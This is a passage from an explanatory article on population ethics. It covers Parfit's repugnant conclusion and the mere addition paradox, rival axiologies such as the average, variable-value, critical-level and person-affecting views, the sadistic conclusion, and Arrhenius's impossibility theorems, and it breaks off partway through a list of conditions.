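# Parfit's repugnant conclusion and the mere addition paradox

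## Parfit's argument in 1984

The repugnant conclusion is the claim that, for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. It belongs to population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, would exist. The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017) named the conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and found it hard to accept. The book also sets out the mere addition paradox, which leads towards the same conclusion from premises that do not mention total happiness. Parfit found no theory that dealt with both to his satisfaction, and philosophers have been looking for one since.

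### Welfare and the total view

Welfare here means how well a life goes for the person who lives it, counting everything that makes it good or bad. The problem arises whether that includes only pleasure and pain or also friendship, knowledge and achievement, but it does require a zero point. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius (2021) defines this point in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* using neutral components. Something in a life is neutral if the life would go exactly as well without it, and a life has zero welfare if it is just as good for the person who lives it as a neutral component. Lives with welfare above zero are worth living. A life barely worth living is only slightly above zero, but it is still good on balance for the person who lives it.

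A population axiology is a ranking of possible populations, which may differ in size, by how good they are. "Good" here applies to outcomes, whether or not anyone is to blame. In Parfit's example, it would have been better if the Lisbon earthquake had not happened, though nobody did wrong. The simplest axiology is the total view, on which one population is better than another if and only if its total welfare is greater. Parfit called it the Impersonal Total Principle. He worded it to cover the quantity of whatever makes life worth living, so that people who care about more than happiness could not dismiss it.

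The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had come close to the repugnant conclusion before Parfit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006), he pointed out that utilitarians should want population to grow past the point where average happiness is greatest, until total happiness is greatest.

Parfit started instead from the non-identity problem. A policy of using up resources changes who is later born. If the people born under it live less well than others would have, but still have lives worth living, the policy has not made them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If the policy is still bad, it must be bad for some reason other than being worse for anyone. The Impersonal Total Principle, which ignores whose welfare is at stake, is a straightforward way to explain why.

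### The repugnant conclusion

Let A be 10 people, each with welfare 100, and let Z be 2,000 people, each with welfare 1. The total is 1,000 in A and 2,000 in Z, so Z is better on the total view. Z would be better even with only 1,001 people. However many people A contains, and however well they live, a large enough Z has a higher total.

As Parfit formulated it, the repugnant conclusion is that for any population of at least ten billion people, all living very well, we can imagine a much larger population that would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. He compared this larger population, Z, to a heap of milk bottles that each hold a single drop. A big enough heap holds more milk than any given number of full bottles. A life in Z might contain ecstasies that only just make up for its agonies, but Parfit asked readers to imagine a drabber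 life with very little happiness.

Parfit accepted that nobody will ever choose between A and Z, since with finite resources, creating a vast population with lives barely worth living would not be the way to produce the most welfare. But he thought that this did not weaken Z as a test of a principle, because Z is only technically impossible, for lack of resources. A case is deeply impossible if it would take a major change in the laws of nature, and then we may be unable to imagine it properly. Parfit put the "utility monster" of the philosopher Robert Nozick in this class. The monster gets so much out of every resource that utilitarians should sacrifice everyone else to it. Its life would have to be millions of times better than the best life anyone has known, and we have no idea what that would be like. We can imagine Z, because we know roughly what a life barely worth living is and need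 only suppose that there are very many of them.

Parfit also argued that the phrase "if other things are equal" does not let us avoid the conclusion. Someone might say that Z would involve injustice between generations, but we can imagine a history in which every generation lives as people in Z do. If Z still seems worse than A in that case, the reason is not such injustice.

Parfit did not prove that Z is worse. He relied on the judgement that it is, so his case against the total view is only as strong as that judgement. He wanted a better account of beneficence, the part of morality concerned with people's welfare, and called this missing account Theory X. It would have to solve the non-identity problem without implying the repugnant conclusion. By the end of the book he had added further requirements, including that it solve the mere addition paradox.

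### Three beliefs that cannot all be true

Rejecting the total view is not enough to avoid Z, because the mere addition paradox leads to Z without assuming that view. The paradox uses two more populations.

| Population | People and welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 10 at 100 and 10 at 50 | 1,500 | 75 |
| B | 20 at 80 | 1,600 | 80 |

A+ comes from A by mere addition, which means adding people whose lives are worth living, who affect no one else and whose existence involves no injustice. Parfit pictured A+ as the world before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, with neither group aware of the other, and A as the same world with the Americas empty. Many people hold three beliefs about these populations:

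- A+ is not worse than A.
- B is better than A+.
- B is worse than A.

Suppose that B is worse than A. Since A+ is worse than B, A+ must also be worse than A, which contradicts the first belief. The three beliefs therefore cannot all be true.

Some people go further and hold that A+ is better than A, because extra good lives improve the world. On their view B is better than A, and the argument can be repeated starting from B. Each round doubles the population and lowers everyone's welfare by a fifth. C is 40 people at 64, D is 80 people at about 51, and after 21 rounds there are about 21 million people at 0.92. The argument thus reaches the repugnant conclusion without any premise about total welfare.

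Parfit considered two reasons for thinking A+ worse than A. The first is that its average is lower, but he thought it absurd to call good lives a bad addition merely because other people live even better. The second, more serious reason is inequality. Ten people in A+ are worse off than ten others through no fault of their own, and Parfit accepted that this is a bad feature of A+. But he denied that every way of removing it would be an improvement. It would be better if the extra people existed and were as well off as the rest, but not if they had never existed. On his view, inequality makes an outcome worse when some existing people fall behind others, but not when it comes only from mere addition.

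Parfit gave a similar answer to people who appeal to maximin, the rule that the best outcome is the one whose worst-off members are best off. Maximin favours A, where the worst-off have 100, over A+, where they have 50, but only because the people at 50 do not exist in A. He imagined a disease that makes everyone outside France sterile. The surviving French are much worse off than they would have been, but still better off than the poorest nation would have been without the disease, so maximin favours the future in which only France survives.

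Inequality remains the best ground for resisting the first step. Arrhenius grants that some philosophers have had quite good reasons to deny that mere addition is harmless, and mentions the great inequality it can create in a perfectly equal population. Someone who thinks inequality is bad however it arises can answer Parfit's question by saying that it would have been better if the extra people had never existed, though this is uncomfortable to say of people whose lives are good and who harm nobody.

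Denying that B is better than A+ seems even harder. In B, the ten better-off people each lose 20 and the ten worse-off people each gain 30, which increases both equality and the sum of benefits. Anyone who denies that this is an improvement must hold that what happens to the best-off matters more than what happens to the worst-off. Parfit called this the Elitist View and pointed out that it would also apply to the actual world, where a loss to some very fortunate Europeans might then count for more than a far greater gain to malnourished children in Africa. A person can rank A above Z because the lives in A are better without accepting the Elitist View, which concerns two groups who both exist and favours the better-off group.

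A reader may also suspect a trick, because the original ten people have each lost 20 by the time we reach B, so perhaps the newcomers were bad for them all along. Parfit answered by moving the case into the past. Suppose that A+ was the actual state of the world in the ninth century and that it never turned into B. No one then suffers a later loss, but we can still ask whether A would have been better and whether a change to B would have been an improvement. Some critics replied that A+ is worse than A only if a change to B was possible. Parfit allowed that what a person ought to do may depend on the other options, but he did not see how the relative goodness of two outcomes could depend on whether a third, which never happens, was possible.

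### The novelist and the two poets

Parfit thought someone could hold that A+ is not worse than A without having to accept the repugnant conclusion that Z is better than A. The argument for that conclusion depends on reading "not worse than" as "at least as good as", and he argued that one outcome can be not worse than another without being at least as good.

Parfit called two things roughly comparable when neither is better but they are not exactly equal, so a slight improvement to one need not make it better than the other. In his example, a novelist and two poets are candidates for a literary prize. Neither the novelist nor the first poet is worse than the other, and the second poet is slightly better than the first. If the novelist and the first poet were exactly equal, the second poet would have to be better than the novelist. But a slight advantage over another poet does not seem to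 guarantee being better than the novelist. Parfit thought such comparisons are rough because there is no precise fact to know, not because we are ignorant of one.

In that case, "not worse than" is not transitive. The first poet is not worse than the novelist, and the novelist is not worse than the second poet, but the first poet *is* worse than the second. The same can be true of populations. If the extra people in A+ had 60 instead of 50, A+ would be better than before, but both versions might still be only roughly comparable with A. So although B is not worse than A, and C is not worse than B, C may be worse than A.

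The escape stops the descent, but it does not preserve all three beliefs. B is still better than something that is not worse than A, so B cannot be worse than A. One gives up a judgement about 20 people at 80 to keep a judgement about millions at 0.92, which seems reasonable if the argument ends there.

### The second version

Parfit then built a version of the argument in which every step is a change for the better. He first conceded, following the philosopher Gregory Kavka, that some lives might be so deprived that it is bad in itself for anyone to live them, even though they are worth living. He called the threshold for such lives the Bad Level and kept all his extra people above it.

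Parfit began with two groups of ten billion people with excellent lives. In a smaller version of his example, 10 people are at 100, 10 are at 90, and the Bad Level is just below 1. In the next population, New A, 20 people are at 105, and about 5.2 million others, in distant solar systems, are at 1. The 20 are all better off than anyone in the first population. The others have lives above the Bad Level, so their existence is not bad in itself, and they affect nobody else. Parfit concluded that New A is better than the first population, not merely "not worse".

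In New B, the top 20 people fall from 105 to 84 while another 20 rise from 1 to 84. The gain is almost four times the loss, and it goes to people who were far worse off. In New C, those 40 people fall by a fifth and 40 more rise to join them, and so on. After 18 rounds all 5.2 million people have about 1.9, and even in the last round the gains are nearly twice the losses. The number of people stays the same from New A onwards, so rough comparability between populations of different sizes cannot block any of these steps. Since "better than" is transitive, the last population is better than the 20 excellent lives.

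Parfit anticipated the reply that New A is only roughly comparable with the starting point. Since every later step is an improvement, anyone who says this must still admit that the final population is not worse than the first, which he found almost as hard to believe.

In a third version, the groups live at different times, with ten billion people alive at any moment. The sun grows hotter, and humanity survives for many thousands of years in caves, with lives not much above the Bad Level. Anyone who rejects the argument's first step must believe it would be better if nobody dug the caves and history ended sooner, even if everyone who did live had a lower quality of life as a result. Parfit called that belief absurd. He ended the book by admitting he had not found Theory X, but said he believed others could.

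### Parity and vagueness

Several philosophers nonetheless thought that rough comparability deserved a proper theory. The economist Mozaffar Qizilbash developed one in *The mere addition paradox, parity and vagueness* (2007), based on parity, a term he took from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two outcomes are on a par when they are comparable but neither is at least as good as the other. On this account, "at least as good as" is still transitive but is incomplete, since it leaves some pairs unranked. In *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, Qizilbash distinguishes parity from plain incomparability by what happens when one of the two things changes. If they are on a par, a slight change may not make one better than the other, but any significant change will.

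On this view, adding people with merely satisfactory lives leaves the world on a par with what it was, while adding flourishing lives makes it better and adding miserable ones makes it worse. No sharp line divides satisfactory lives from flourishing ones, so the edges of this neutral range are vague. If lives at 50 are merely satisfactory, A+ is on a par with A, and B can be better than A+ without being better than A.

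Qizilbash answers several objections from John Broome, another Oxford philosopher. One is that "neutral" most naturally means "equal", so introducing a special relation looks like a fudge. Qizilbash replies that comparing a world in which someone exists with one in which they do not is complex, just as comparing a poet with a novelist is, even if only one value, such as achievement, is at stake.

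Broome makes a deeper objection, that this neutrality is "greedy". Suppose that 50 and 80 both lie in the neutral range. In the move from A to B, ten people are added at 80, which is supposed to be neutral, and the original ten lose 20 each, which is bad. Together these changes should make things worse. Yet on the parity view B is not worse than A, so the neutral additions have cancelled out a loss of 200. Qizilbash answers that his view was only meant to cover mere addition, where nobody loses anything. That position is consistent but narrow, and Parfit's second version is not a case of mere addition. To resist its first step, a defender of parity would have to let millions of neutral additions cancel out a *gain* to everyone at the top, which is the kind of greed Broome describes.

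### Parfit's second attempt

Parfit returned to the problem in his Rolf Schock Prize lecture, where he proposed that a difference in the number of people makes worlds less precisely comparable. Richard Yetter Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, observes that this would support the claim that Z is not better than A, but not the stronger claim that Z is worse. The proposal also does not apply to steps in which the number of people stays the same. Arrhenius criticised it and urged Parfit to look for imprecision in conflicts between values instead, and Parfit revised his text at the last minute to do so.

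The published version, *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Parfit 2016), begins with comparisons such as that between Einstein and Bach. Each was clearly a greater genius than many bad practitioners of the other's art, so the two are comparable, but nobody would suppose that they might be precisely equal. Parfit then considers what he calls the Continuum Argument, which assumes that for any population of good lives, a much larger one with slightly lower welfare would be better. Repeating this step often enough leads to Z. Parfit answers that the larger population is at most imprecisely equal to the smaller. Many such steps can lead to a world that is plainly worse, just as many small changes could lead from one poet to a much better one by way of a novelist. He combines this with a claim of lexical superiority, that enough excellent lives are better than any number of much poorer ones.

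Parfit may not have needed imprecision for this. Broome's *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy* (2025) shows that the Continuum Argument is invalid as it stands. Its premise guarantees that some lower level of welfare is always available, but not that the levels ever get down to 1. They could run 100, 75, 62.5, 56.25 and so on, each population better than the last, and never reach 50. One can repair the argument by requiring a finite series of improvements that ends at a life barely worth living. But Broome points out that this premise is equivalent to the repugnant conclusion, so people who reject the conclusion have no reason to grant it.

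Two further arguments support the individual steps and are harder to dismiss. In what Parfit calls the Up Down Argument, a population with a welfare level of 100 is replaced by Alpha, a population in which the same number of people have 200 and a million times as many others have 1. Then everyone moves to 2. Parfit accepts the first change as an improvement but rejects the second. Lives at 2 would contain no art or science and no deep love or friendship. He thinks this loss makes the final world worse than Alpha, even though welfare there is greater in total and more equally shared.

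The other argument is harder for Parfit to resist. It starts again with a population at 100. In Raised A Plus, the same number of people have 101 and a million times as many others have 95. In B, all of them have 99. Both changes look like improvements, and together they imply that a small loss of quality can be worth a large gain in numbers. Repeating them at 99, 98 and so on leads to Z in steps of fixed size, so Broome's converging series does not help Parfit unless one of the changes stops being an improvement at some level. Parfit says that B is only imprecisely as good as Raised A Plus, because the best lives in B are slightly less good. He admits that this is not plausible in itself. He accepts it because the repugnant conclusion is even less plausible, although in 1984 he had insisted on judging each comparison apart from the rest of the argument.

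Arrhenius doubts that values conflict in this case. The best things in life get slightly worse for the few who fall from 101 to 99, but they may get better for the many who rise from 95, so B seems better in quality too. The best things might even be the same in both populations, with only the pains spread differently.

A life with sixty splendid years followed by twenty of horrible suffering might have barely positive welfare, although it contains everything that makes the best lives good. Parfit called a world of such lives Roller-Coaster Z and set it aside. Arrhenius argues that he should not have. If an appeal to lost quality cannot stop the argument from concluding that Roller-Coaster Z is better than A, we can compare Roller-Coaster Z with an equally large drab world in which everyone has slightly higher welfare. The drab world is surely better than Roller-Coaster Z, so it would also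 be better than A. One could deny that a drab life can ever have higher welfare than a roller-coaster life, but a roller-coaster life with enough suffering is not worth living at all.

Arrhenius answers the objection that the levelling in B sets a few great losses against many small gains, which might be hard to weigh. He breaks such a change into steps in which one of the best-off people loses slightly and a number of the worst-off each gain at least as much. He argues that even if one gain and one loss of that size were only roughly comparable, the gains should outweigh the loss once enough people gain. In Parfit's example, for each person who loses 2, a million people gain 4.

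## Theories built to avoid the conclusion, from the 1980s on

Parfit tried to escape the repugnant conclusion by making comparisons between populations imprecise. Most philosophers and economists who shared his aim kept the comparisons precise and looked for a better formula than adding up everyone's welfare. They tried averages, totals that level off as the population grows, and totals that count only the welfare above some threshold. Others rejected any such formula because they thought what matters is whether an outcome is better or worse for particular people.

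### The average view

On the average view, one population is better than another if and only if its average welfare is higher. A averages 100 and Z averages 1, so A is better however many people Z contains. The view also blocks the first step of the mere addition paradox, since it ranks A+ below A.

Parfit objected that, on this view, the best possible history might be one in which only Adam and Eve ever live. It would be worse if a billion billion other people lived instead, almost as well. He found this hard to believe but not absurd, whereas he did find the view's implication about mere addition absurd. And because the average includes everyone who ever lives, the case for having a child depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. The better they lived, the more likely a new child is to lower the average. Parfit thought it obvious that research in Egyptology has no bearing on whether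 to have children.

The average view is even less plausible when applied to lives that are not worth living. In Parfit's Hell One, ten people suffer agony for fifty years. In Hell Two, ten million people suffer the same agony for fifty years less a day. Hell Two has the better average, although it contains nearly a million times as much suffering. In Hell Three, tyrants torment almost everyone and truthfully promise to make any new children suffer slightly less. On this view, having the children would be an improvement because it would raise the average.

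A defender of the average view can reply that only some people should count towards the average. If only those alive after we act count, then on this view we could improve the world by killing everyone except the best-off. Counting all present and future people avoids that, but the value of having a child now still depends on how well people will live in the distant future. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, is more sympathetic. Many people feel that creating a happy person is neutral, and he argues that an average view that allows some incomparability captures this better than a theory on which populations of different sizes are never comparable. He finds the resulting view problematic but worth taking seriously.

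### Variable-value views

In *Value and population size* (Hurka 1983), the philosopher Thomas Hurka looked for a compromise, starting from the thought that extra people matter more when there are few people than when there are many. On such a view, Noah had a much stronger obligation to procreate after the Flood than we have today (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng gave the idea an exact form. He multiplied average welfare by a function of population size, f(n) = 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹, where k lies between 0 and 1. If k is 0.9, the first person adds 1 to the multiplier, the next adds 0.9, the next 0.81, and so on. This gives f(n) = (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1, which approaches 10 without reaching it. For A the multiplier is about 6.5, so A scores about 651. For Z the multiplier is almost 10, but average welfare is only 1, so Z scores less than 10 however many people it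 contains.

In Parfit's series, A+ scores about 659 and B about 703, so both are better than A. If 20 people at 40 then join B, the score drops to 591. Levelling everyone to 64 gives C and raises the score to 631, which is still below A's. Extra people can make up for lower quality of life only while the population is small.

Mere addition therefore becomes harmful at some point. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, proves that this happens for every choice of k. For any equal population of good lives, adding an equal number of people at some lower but still positive level of welfare makes things worse. Ng's form also inherits the problem of Hell Three, because adding bad lives can raise the score. A hundred people at −100 score about −1,000, but adding another hundred at −50 raises the score to about −750.

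One could let the value of good lives level off while the badness of suffering grows without limit. Parfit had already tried a similar view that put a ceiling on the value of happiness within any one period. He then imagined an enormous future population in which nearly everyone lives splendidly, but one person in ten billion has a disease that makes life not worth living. If these lives are spread across different centuries, the outcome is very good. If the same lives all fall within one century, the value of the good lives reaches its ceiling while the suffering keeps adding up, and the outcome is very bad. Parfit named this the Absurd Conclusion and gave up the ceiling.

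Ng granted that his theory violates mere addition, but answered that a value of k close to 1 would confine the violations to less compelling cases, where the newcomers are much worse off than everyone else or the population is already very large. But Arrhenius notes that the theory then behaves more like the total view. With k at 0.9999, A scores about 1,000 and Z about 1,813, so Z is now better than A. The repugnant conclusion is still false in its general form, because no number of people at 1 can score more than 10,000, and 101 people at 100 score more than that.

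Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, apply more realistic numbers to this problem. They suppose that humanity has a vast future in which most people live much better than anyone does today. Adding one more happy professor from our own time, at no cost to anyone else, would surely not make that history worse. But the professor lowers the average of an already enormous population, so extra people must keep nearly all their value even at that size. They set the parameters of two theories to meet this requirement, one in Ng's style and one that ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each successive person less weight.

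They then take ten billion people with very good lives and ask how many people, each with 1 per cent of that welfare, would make a better outcome. The answer is about a trillion on the total view, 1.30 trillion on the theory in Ng's style and 1.13 trillion on the other. Anyone who rejected the total view because of how it ranks such cases therefore gains very little from either theory. A defender can still cap how much any one person's welfare counts, as Spears and Stefánsson acknowledge, but then some very large gains to people who are already well off do not make the outcome better.

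Theodore Sider (1991) offered a different compromise, arguing that some theories of this family do respect mere addition. His principle lists the good lives from best to worst and multiplies their values by 1, k, k² and so on, so adding people at the bottom of the list never reduces the weight of anyone above them. It lists lives not worth living separately, starting with the worst.

With k at 0.9, A scores 651 and Z 10, as in Ng's form, but A+ scores about 765 and B only 703. Levelling is now a change for the worse, because the best-off people carry the most weight. This is the Elitist View that Parfit thought nobody could accept, and Sider himself did not advocate the principle, because of what it implies about distribution. Arrhenius adds an example from the philosopher Krister Bykvist. Suppose a hundred people live at −100, and we can add another person at −100 together with one person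 at 1. Adding the pair counts as an improvement, because the new sufferer comes near the end of a long list and counts for almost nothing, while the person at 1 comes first on the other list and counts in full.

### Critical levels

A critical-level view still adds up contributions from each person, but each contribution is the person's welfare minus a fixed level c, so adding someone improves the outcome only if their welfare is above c. The total view is the special case in which c is zero, as *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) points out. The economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed the view in 1984 and developed it with Walter Bossert, and Broome has also defended a version. If c is 10, each person in A contributes 90 and each person in Z contributes −9, so A scores 900 and Z scores −18,000.

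On this view, the early steps of Parfit's series are improvements. A+ scores 1,300 and B 1,400, and each round of addition and levelling is an improvement until there are 5,120 people at about 13. Whether that is a satisfactory place to stop depends on what a life at 13 is like. Parfit saw that any theory of this kind implies a weaker repugnant conclusion, in which enough lives just above the threshold are better than any given number of excellent ones. Here, 901 people at 11 are better than A. Raising c makes this easier to accept, but then adding some people whose lives are clearly good counts as making things worse.

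It can also rank an outcome as worse when everyone in it is better off. Arrhenius describes a case in which having children also benefits the parents. Suppose that each member of a childless couple has a welfare of 5, and that with two children all four people would have 6. The childless couple scores −10 and the family −16. The family therefore counts as the worse outcome, even though average welfare, total welfare and the parents' own welfare are all higher and everyone is equally well off.

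Kavka's version treats lives between zero and the critical level as neutral, so it avoids the claim that a good life can make the world worse. Parfit objected to a similar proposal, which he called the appeal to the Valueless Level. He described a long future in which enormous numbers of people live just below that level and one in ten billion has a life not worth living. On this proposal, the good lives add nothing and the bad ones add up, so it would be better if there were no future people at all.

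### Person-affecting views

All these formulas treat welfare as a quantity to be arranged in the best way, no matter who has it. Parfit quotes a writer named Mackaye who took this to an extreme. Mackaye compared sentient beings to boilers, and argued that just as an engineer chooses the boilers that turn coal into steam most efficiently, justice requires choosing the beings that turn resources into happiness most efficiently. The philosopher Jan Narveson thought this was backwards. He held that happiness is good because it is good for people, so making existing people happier is good, but creating new happy people is neutral.

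Parfit turned the idea into what he called the narrow principle, under which an outcome is worse if it is either worse for or bad for the people who exist in it. Suppose the 2,000 people in Z are all different from the ten in A. Z is not worse for them than A, where they would never have existed, and it is not bad for them, because their lives are worth living. The principle therefore implies that Z is not worse than A. That is only part of the repugnant conclusion, but Parfit expected most people to find it hard to believe.

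If the ten people in A also exist in Z, their welfare falls from 100 to 1, and a person-affecting theorist can say that Z is worse for them. Some theorists get this result by ignoring anyone who exists in only one outcome. But it is strange for the comparison to depend on whether the same ten people exist in both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that, on this approach, tiny gains to people who exist either way can outweigh huge losses to people who exist in only one outcome.

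The narrow principle is attractive because it would explain why it is wrong to have a child who will suffer terribly, although there is no duty to have a happy one. Parfit thought this would have been the best explanation, but he rejected the principle because it cannot solve the non-identity problem and can contradict itself. Suppose that in one outcome Jack has a wretched life and Jill never exists, and in the other Jill has a wretched life and Jack never exists. Each outcome is bad for someone for whom the other would not have been bad, so the principle implies that each is worse than the other.

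The natural repair is to allow that being brought into existence with a good life benefits a person. Parfit's wide total principle favours the outcome that gives people the greatest sum of benefits, including the benefit of existing. It solves the non-identity problem, because the people who would live if we conserved resources would receive greater benefits than those who would live if we did not. But it still leads to the repugnant conclusion, because it ranks Z above A, just as the total view does. Parfit thought the conclusion was harder to resist in this form, because the principle appeals only to what is good for people and so cannot be accused of treating them as containers for happiness.

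Parfit's wide average principle uses the average benefit per person instead. It ranks A above Z and solves the non-identity problem, but like the average view it gives no weight to the number of people, and it implies that the best possible history could contain just one person. Parfit also tried counting what people would gain or lose if one population replaced another. Moving from A to B gives ten newcomers 80 each and takes 20 from each of the original ten, an average gain of 30. Staying at A would spare the original people a loss of only 20 each, so B is better. By the same reasoning, C is better than B, and D is better than C. But when A is compared directly with D, staying at A spares each of the ten a loss of about 49, while moving to D brings an average gain of only 39, so A is better than D. Parfit found the same kind of contradiction with slightly different numbers.

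Later writers, including the philosopher Melinda Roberts, have continued to work on person-affecting theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, looser readings of the restriction avoid some of these problems but again imply the repugnant conclusion.

### The sadistic conclusion

The average view, Ng's form and the critical-level view share another problem, which Arrhenius named the sadistic conclusion in 2000. They imply that it can be better to add lives not worth living than to add lives worth living, when neither addition affects anyone else. Suppose we can add to A either one person at −10 or 90 people at 1.

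| View | A plus one person at −10 | A plus 90 people at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 990 | 1,090 |
| Average view | 90 | 10.9 |
| Ng's form, k = 0.9 | 618 | 109 |
| Critical-level view, c = 10 | 880 | 90 |

Adding the 90 people is better than adding the suffering person only on the total view. The average view favors adding the suffering person, which lowers A's average by 10 points, whereas adding the 90 people lowers it by 89. The critical-level view also favors adding the suffering person, who subtracts 20 from the total, while the 90 people subtract 9 each, or 810 in all.

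The sadistic conclusion is less surprising than its name suggests, because it follows almost at once from rejecting mere addition. If adding 90 people at 1 makes A much worse, then adding one slightly bad life will probably do less damage. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson accept this and hold that, if we must choose, we should give up mere addition to avoid the repugnant conclusion. The philosopher Erik Carlson doubts that the sadistic conclusion is unacceptable. That is a fair answer to the case in the table, but it is much less persuasive against a stronger version that affects the critical-level view. On that view, ten people at −100, with nobody else in existence, score −1,100, while a population of 123 people at 1 scores −1,107. The view therefore implies that it would be better for ten people to live in torment than for 123 people to have lives that are, on balance, good for them.

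Kavka's neutral range avoids the result in the table, since the 90 people then subtract nothing. Another way to soften the result is to replace the single critical level with a range, so that one population is at least as good as another only if it scores at least as well at every level in the range. When neither population meets this test, parity theorists such as Qizilbash say the two are on a par. With a range from 0 to 10, adding the person at −10 is better at some levels and adding the 90 people is better at others, so neither addition is better overall. But A is then no longer better than Z. If the range starts at 3 instead, A is better than Z at every level, but adding the suffering person is also better than adding the 90 people at every level. Nebel also endorses Broome's complaint that the range is ad hoc. Parity normally reflects a conflict between values, as when a student must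 choose between fighting in a war and caring for his mother, and adding a good life involves no such conflict. In *The structure of critical sets* (2025), the economists Bossert, Cato and Kamaga try to clear up ambiguities in earlier work on these ranges.

Bossert, Cato and Kamaga had already shown in *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (2022) that this conflict arises for a wide class of theories. The class consists of every theory that scores a population whose members all have the same welfare by subtracting a fixed reference level from that welfare level and multiplying the result by a function of population size that never decreases. It includes the total, average and critical-level views, as well as Ng's and Sider's. The three economists also assume a mild limit property, under which adding enough people at one welfare level to any population makes it about as good as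 if everyone had that level. They prove that if a theory with this property avoids the repugnant conclusion, it must imply the sadistic conclusion and violate mere addition.

In theories like Ng's, the multiplier has a ceiling. If a great many people are already at 100, adding one person at −10 leaves an outcome about as good as everyone having 100. Adding a vast number of people at 1 instead gives an outcome about as good as everyone having 1. The multiplier was already near its ceiling, so the extra people cannot make up for the lower average.

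The theorem does not apply to Sider's principle, which lacks the limit property because the best-off person keeps full weight in a population of any size. Some theories that rank populations by their worst-off member also avoid both conclusions, for a similar reason. But under a maximin rule, a tiny gain to one person can outweigh an enormous loss to everyone else.

In *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2022), the economist Norihito Sakamoto found another way to avoid the repugnant conclusion while keeping four standard conditions: it makes no difference which person has which level of welfare, raising one person's welfare without lowering anyone else's is an improvement, transfers from better-off to worse-off people do no harm, and small changes in welfare cause no jumps in the ranking. His rule adds together a transformed total that cannot rise above a fixed ceiling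 and the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n people's welfare. He sets the geometric mean to zero if anyone's welfare is zero or below.

Suppose the transformed total starts at zero and has a ceiling of 10. Z then scores at most 11, while A scores at least 100. Adding 90 people at 1 to A cuts the geometric mean from 100 to about 1.6, but adding one person at −10 cuts it to zero and also lowers the transformed total. Adding the 90 people is therefore better, and the rule avoids both conclusions.

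Sakamoto gives up the condition that a large enough gain for everyone else can make up for adding one person with zero welfare to a happy population. Under his rule, one such person reduces the geometric mean to zero, however much the others gain. He imagines a "galactic utopia" of trillions of happy people, ruined by the arrival of one person whose life is neither good nor bad, and he calls this unacceptable. He can restore the condition by allowing jumps in the ranking, but under the rule he constructs to show this, one slightly bad life outweighs any improvement in the lives of any number of happy people.

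## Impossibility theorems and the ways round them, 1989 to 2026

Each of these theories avoids the repugnant conclusion but has other consequences that are hard to accept. From 1989 onwards, several philosophers and economists tried to prove that any theory would have at least one such consequence. An impossibility theorem in this field proves that no ranking of populations can satisfy every condition on a list. Its force depends on how hard the conditions are to give up, so later authors have mostly tried to replace doubtful conditions with weaker ones.

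### A proof in two steps

Arrhenius traces the shortest of these proofs to a 1989 article by Ng, and the philosopher Michael Huemer used a version of it in 2008. If the ten people in A rise from 100 to 101 and 1,990 people are added at 0.4, total welfare is 1,806. Leveling everyone to 1 then gives Z, with a total of 2,000.

*A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Population Ethics* (2026) restates Huemer's premises. Benign addition holds that an outcome improves if everyone in it becomes better off and some new people with worthwhile lives join them. Non-anti-egalitarianism holds that, for a fixed set of people, an outcome is better if total and average welfare are higher and welfare is more equally distributed. Together with transitivity, these premises imply that Z is better than A.

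This is much quicker than Parfit's second version, but the levelling is easier to reject. It takes 100 from each of ten people to give 0.6 to each of 1,990, much like the levelling that Parfit rejected in his Up Down Argument. Arrhenius replies that the good things in life could be as good as before, only more evenly spread. That is easy to imagine when people fall from 100 to 80, but much harder when they fall from 101 to 1.

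### Arrhenius's theorem of 2000

In 2000 Arrhenius dropped mere addition and found that the trouble remained. He asked for a theory that avoids the repugnant conclusion, the sadistic conclusion and the anti-egalitarian conclusion, which is that an unequal population can be better than an equal one of the same size with a higher total. He also imposed three conditions:

- **Dominance.** If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than everyone in the other, the better-off population is better.
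- **Addition.** If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone already there, it is at least as bad to add more people who are worse off still.
- **Minimal non-extreme priority.** For some number n, adding n excellent lives and one slightly bad life is at least as good as adding n + 1 lives barely worth living.

No complete ranking can meet all of these requirements. The total view implies the first of the three conclusions. The average view, Ng's form and critical-level views imply the second, and Sider's principle implies the third. Maximin avoids all three but violates the priority condition, because it lets a single slightly bad life outweigh any number of excellent ones. Sakamoto's rule also violates this condition, for a similar reason.

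The proof depends on the ranking being complete. If some populations are incomparable, avoiding the repugnant conclusion requires only that A is not worse than Z, whereas the proof needs A to be at least as good as Z. Arrhenius conceded this, but he doubted that anyone who cares only about welfare, and can compare it between people, could explain why excellent lives and drab ones should be incomparable.

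### The sixth theorem

The 2000 theorem poses no problem for anyone who accepts the repugnant conclusion, as the philosophers R. M. Hare and Torbjörn Tännsjö did. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), Arrhenius therefore replaced it with the very repugnant conclusion, which is harder to accept. It is the claim that, for any population of excellent lives and any number of terrible lives, those terrible lives together with enough lives barely worth living would be better than the excellent lives. On the total view, for example, ten people at −100 and 2,001 people at 1 are together better than A, because their welfare adds up to 1,001 and A's adds up to 1,000.

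Arrhenius suggests that someone might accept that Z is better than A but reject this, because suffering matters more than happiness. But giving suffering a fixed extra weight is not enough. If suffering counted ten times as much as happiness, a population of the same ten people in torment and 11,001 people at 1 would still be better than A.

The theorem, the sixth and strongest in a series, has five conditions:

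- **Egalitarian dominance.** A perfectly equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other.
- **Non-elitism.** A slight loss to one well-off person is acceptable if enough worse-off people rise to the level that person falls to.
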